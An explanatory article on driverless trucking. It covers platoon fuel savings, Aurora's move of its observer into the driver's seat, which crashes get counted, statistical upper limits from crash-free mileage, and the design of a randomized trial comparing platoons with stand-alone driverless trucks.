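Peloton's older system kept a driver in both trucks, so a fleet could save fuel but not wages. Suppose the second truck drives 100,000 miles a year at 6.5 miles per gallon, with diesel at $4 a gallon. If it spends half of those miles in a platoon and uses 6% less fuel there, it saves about $1,850 a year. The lead truck saves less. These savings have to cover the equipment on both trucks and the work of finding two loads going the same way at the same time.

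Removing the second driver saves far more, but a developer has to pay for years of engineering and testing before it can offer customers that saving. Locomation's roadmap scheduled driverless followers for 2023, the year the company ran into trouble.

Neither a company's survival nor its closure tells us much about the safety of its trucks. Aurora took in $2 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). It could absorb the loss because it had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. If its investors had backed out earlier, Aurora would have closed, even though its trucks and crash record would have been the same.

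### Who was in Aurora's driver's seat

When Aurora started its driverless service in Texas in spring 2025, nobody sat behind the wheel, although an observer rode in the back on some trips. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reported that the company moved the observer to the driver's seat less than three weeks later. According to Urmson's *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025), PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for the change because they contained prototype parts.

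Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the company's testing showed the observer was unnecessary for safety. But Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reports that the observer could intervene if needed. Both statements could be true, since a person told not to drive may still grab the wheel when a truck heads for a barrier. A count of collisions would not include a crash prevented this way. To judge the record, outsiders would need to know how often observers touched the controls, including the times it turned out to be unnecessary.

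Aurora's trucks had covered just over 6,000 driverless miles when the observer moved into the driver's seat. They passed 100,000 in early October, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026. Aurora told investors that the total was nearly 440,000 by the end of June. In May 2026 the company was still waiting for new trucks that would let it run without the observer PACCAR wanted, according to its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), so nearly all of the 440,000 miles were probably driven with somebody in the driver's seat. Aurora also reports over 4.5 million commercial miles by the end of January, but most of those were supervised by an operator.

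Aurora's new trucks entered service in July 2026 with nobody behind the wheel. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Roush, the company fitting Aurora's equipment to the trucks, aimed to be equipping them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. One of the first routes carries sand between Midland and Monahans in West Texas, largely on Interstate 20.

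These trucks come from another manufacturer, International. PACCAR's chief executive said in July that the company did not yet plan to remove drivers from its automated trucks, according to Transport Topics. Aurora thus removed the observer by changing trucks, while PACCAR's doubts about its own vehicles remained. At the end of July, only a handful of the 25 trucks Aurora had running were the new model. Aurora planned to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and Volvo trucks with its system are due to start driverless service in early 2027, according to Aurora (2026).

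Aurora is also the only developer with a substantial US record of running stand-alone driverless trucks on public highways, since Kodiak had not begun its driverless highway service by the start of December 2026.

### Collisions that Aurora does not count

Aurora reports zero "Aurora Driver-attributed" collisions. That count excludes collisions Aurora attributes to someone else, such as one in which a vehicle sideswiped an Aurora trailer between Fort Worth and El Paso. That trip, however, had an operator aboard.

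An earlier collision of this kind put a safety operator in hospital. In May 2022 she was at the wheel of an automated Waymo truck travelling north on Interstate 45 near Ennis, Texas, when a passing truck moved into its lane and forced it off the road, according to the operator's account in *Behind the scenes of Waymo’s worst automated truck crash*. Waymo called her injuries "moderate", and the other truck did not stop. A count of collisions attributed to the automation would presumably omit this one, but a safety comparison should include it, because a more cautious driver or system might have seen the other truck drifting and braked earlier.

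US regulators collect reports on a broader set of crashes. Developers must report the more serious crashes involving automated driving systems within five days and others monthly, according to NHTSA. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analyzes these reports and includes crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if an observer took over at the last moment.

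But the companies file the reports themselves, and the reports don't include how many miles each fleet drove. Espeland, who works for NHTSA, presents her results as descriptive statistics and says that "no safety claims are being made." If a person driving the front truck of a platoon by hand crashes and the automated follower stops safely, the crash might not appear among those of automated vehicles, although it should count against the platoon.

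### What zero crashes can prove

Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. Suppose a truck has a constant chance of crashing, *r*, in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the crash rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

A fleet with a crash rate above this limit would have had at least one crash more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than the limit.

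| Record with no counted crashes | Amount | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora before the observer changed seats | 6,000 miles | 500 per million miles |
| Aurora to January 2026 | 250,000 miles | 12 per million miles |
| Aurora to June 2026 | 440,000 miles | 6.8 per million miles |
| Aurora's warning beacons while flashing | 10 hours | 0.3 per hour |

The last row means that the beacon trial could not rule out a crash rate as high as one every three hours or so, although nobody expects the true rate to be anywhere near that high.

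US large trucks had roughly 500,000 police-reported crashes a year in the early 2020s over about 330 billion miles, according to federal estimates, or about 1.5 per million miles. Aurora's record to June 2026 is therefore compatible with a crash rate anywhere from far below the average for human-driven trucks to more than four times that average. An average human-driven fleet would be expected to have 0.66 crashes over the same distance, with a 52% chance of having none. If only half of that fleet's crashes were attributable to its trucks, it would have a 72% chance of reporting zero "attributed" collisions.

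The rarer the crash, the more miles it takes to show that automation does at least as well as people do:

| Type of crash | Approximate US rate per million truck miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 1.5 | 2 million |
| Crash with an injury | 0.35 | 9 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.016 | 190 million |

A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would cover 2 million miles in five or six weeks but would need more than nine years to cover 190 million. A single crash would increase the miles needed, because it raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

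The national average is a lenient standard for Aurora because it includes city streets, rural two-lane roads and snow. Aurora's trucks mostly drive on southern interstates and avoided bad weather in 2025, and human drivers also crash less often on those roads in fair conditions. The calculation also depends on the truck staying the same, but Aurora has since changed the vehicle, the sensors and the software. The earlier miles are evidence about the new trucks only to the extent that the old and new systems behave alike.

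KargoBot's total of 15 million kilometres (about 9.3 million miles) would be large enough to be informative if follower trucks had driven all of it with empty cabs and an outsider had confirmed that there were no crashes. The upper limit on the crash rate would then be 0.32 per million miles, well below the US average for police-reported crashes. KargoBot could therefore add more to the evidence by publishing every crash and who was in its cabs than by driving several million more kilometres.

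### What a fair test would look like

An experiment could take pairs of loads going from the same depot to the same destination and randomly assign each pair to either a human-led platoon with a driverless follower or two stand-alone driverless trucks. A third group would use two trucks that each have a driver and good driver assistance, to show whether either kind of automation improves on the best ordinary trucking. With thousands of pairs over the same routes and seasons, each group would face a similar mix of traffic and weather.

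The lottery has to assign each load to a group before anyone decides whether the weather is good enough to leave. Otherwise, dispatchers might send the platoons out on the snowy days. The researchers would then follow every load until it arrived, including loads that waited a day or that the fleet moved to a human-driven truck. They would attribute any crash on the replacement trip to the load's original group.

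Cancelled and delayed trips also matter for the claim that a lead driver keeps freight moving. Aurora reported 100% on-time performance for 2025, although weather constrained its Texas operations about 40% of the time that year. Presumably the company did not count a load as late if weather kept it from being scheduled on a driverless truck. If a fleet counted every load, it could measure how many hours a lead driver saves and how many extra crashes, if any, come with them.

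Researchers would need to count each truck's miles separately, so that a two-truck platoon covering 100 miles adds 200 truck miles. They should also report crashes per tonne-mile, because the trips are made to move freight. Suppose two-truck platoons and stand-alone trucks both crash 1.5 times per million truck miles, but lead trucks drive 5% further because they sometimes have to turn back for a stranded follower. That adds 2.5% to the platoons' total truck miles, so they would have 2.5% more crashes for the same freight despite having the same crash rate per mile. If both trucks in a platoon are involved in a collision, researchers should count it as one crash involving two trucks and report the number of people hurt separately.

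Staffing the cabs is harder to arrange, because a safety driver in the follower would protect the public early on but would also hide the failures the test is meant to find. A reasonable compromise is to begin with safety drivers, record every time they touch the controls, and use only the later trips with empty cabs for the main comparison. Reviewers independent of the developers should check the video of each collision, regardless of fault, along with emergency stops and time spent stopped on the shoulder or in a lane.

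Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose stand-alone trucks have 1.5 crashes per million miles and a lead driver halves that. Each group would then need around 30 million truck miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the lead driver cut crashes by only a fifth, each would need about 235 million. Snow and ice, where supporters expect the greatest benefit, make up a small part of most fleets' driving, so a result for winter alone would take longer. Hard braking, near misses and roadside stops happen much more often, so a trial could detect changes in them sooner, but a platoon could brake hard less often and still have worse crashes.

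There is no sign that anyone has run a test like this. The Alberta trial compared road surfaces in winter, but both trucks had drivers, and there were no stand-alone driverless trucks for comparison. The expressways between Beijing and Tianjin would be a practical place to start, since Pony.ai already has permits to run following trucks there without drivers. The test would also need stand-alone trucks with the same automation, running on the same days, for comparison.
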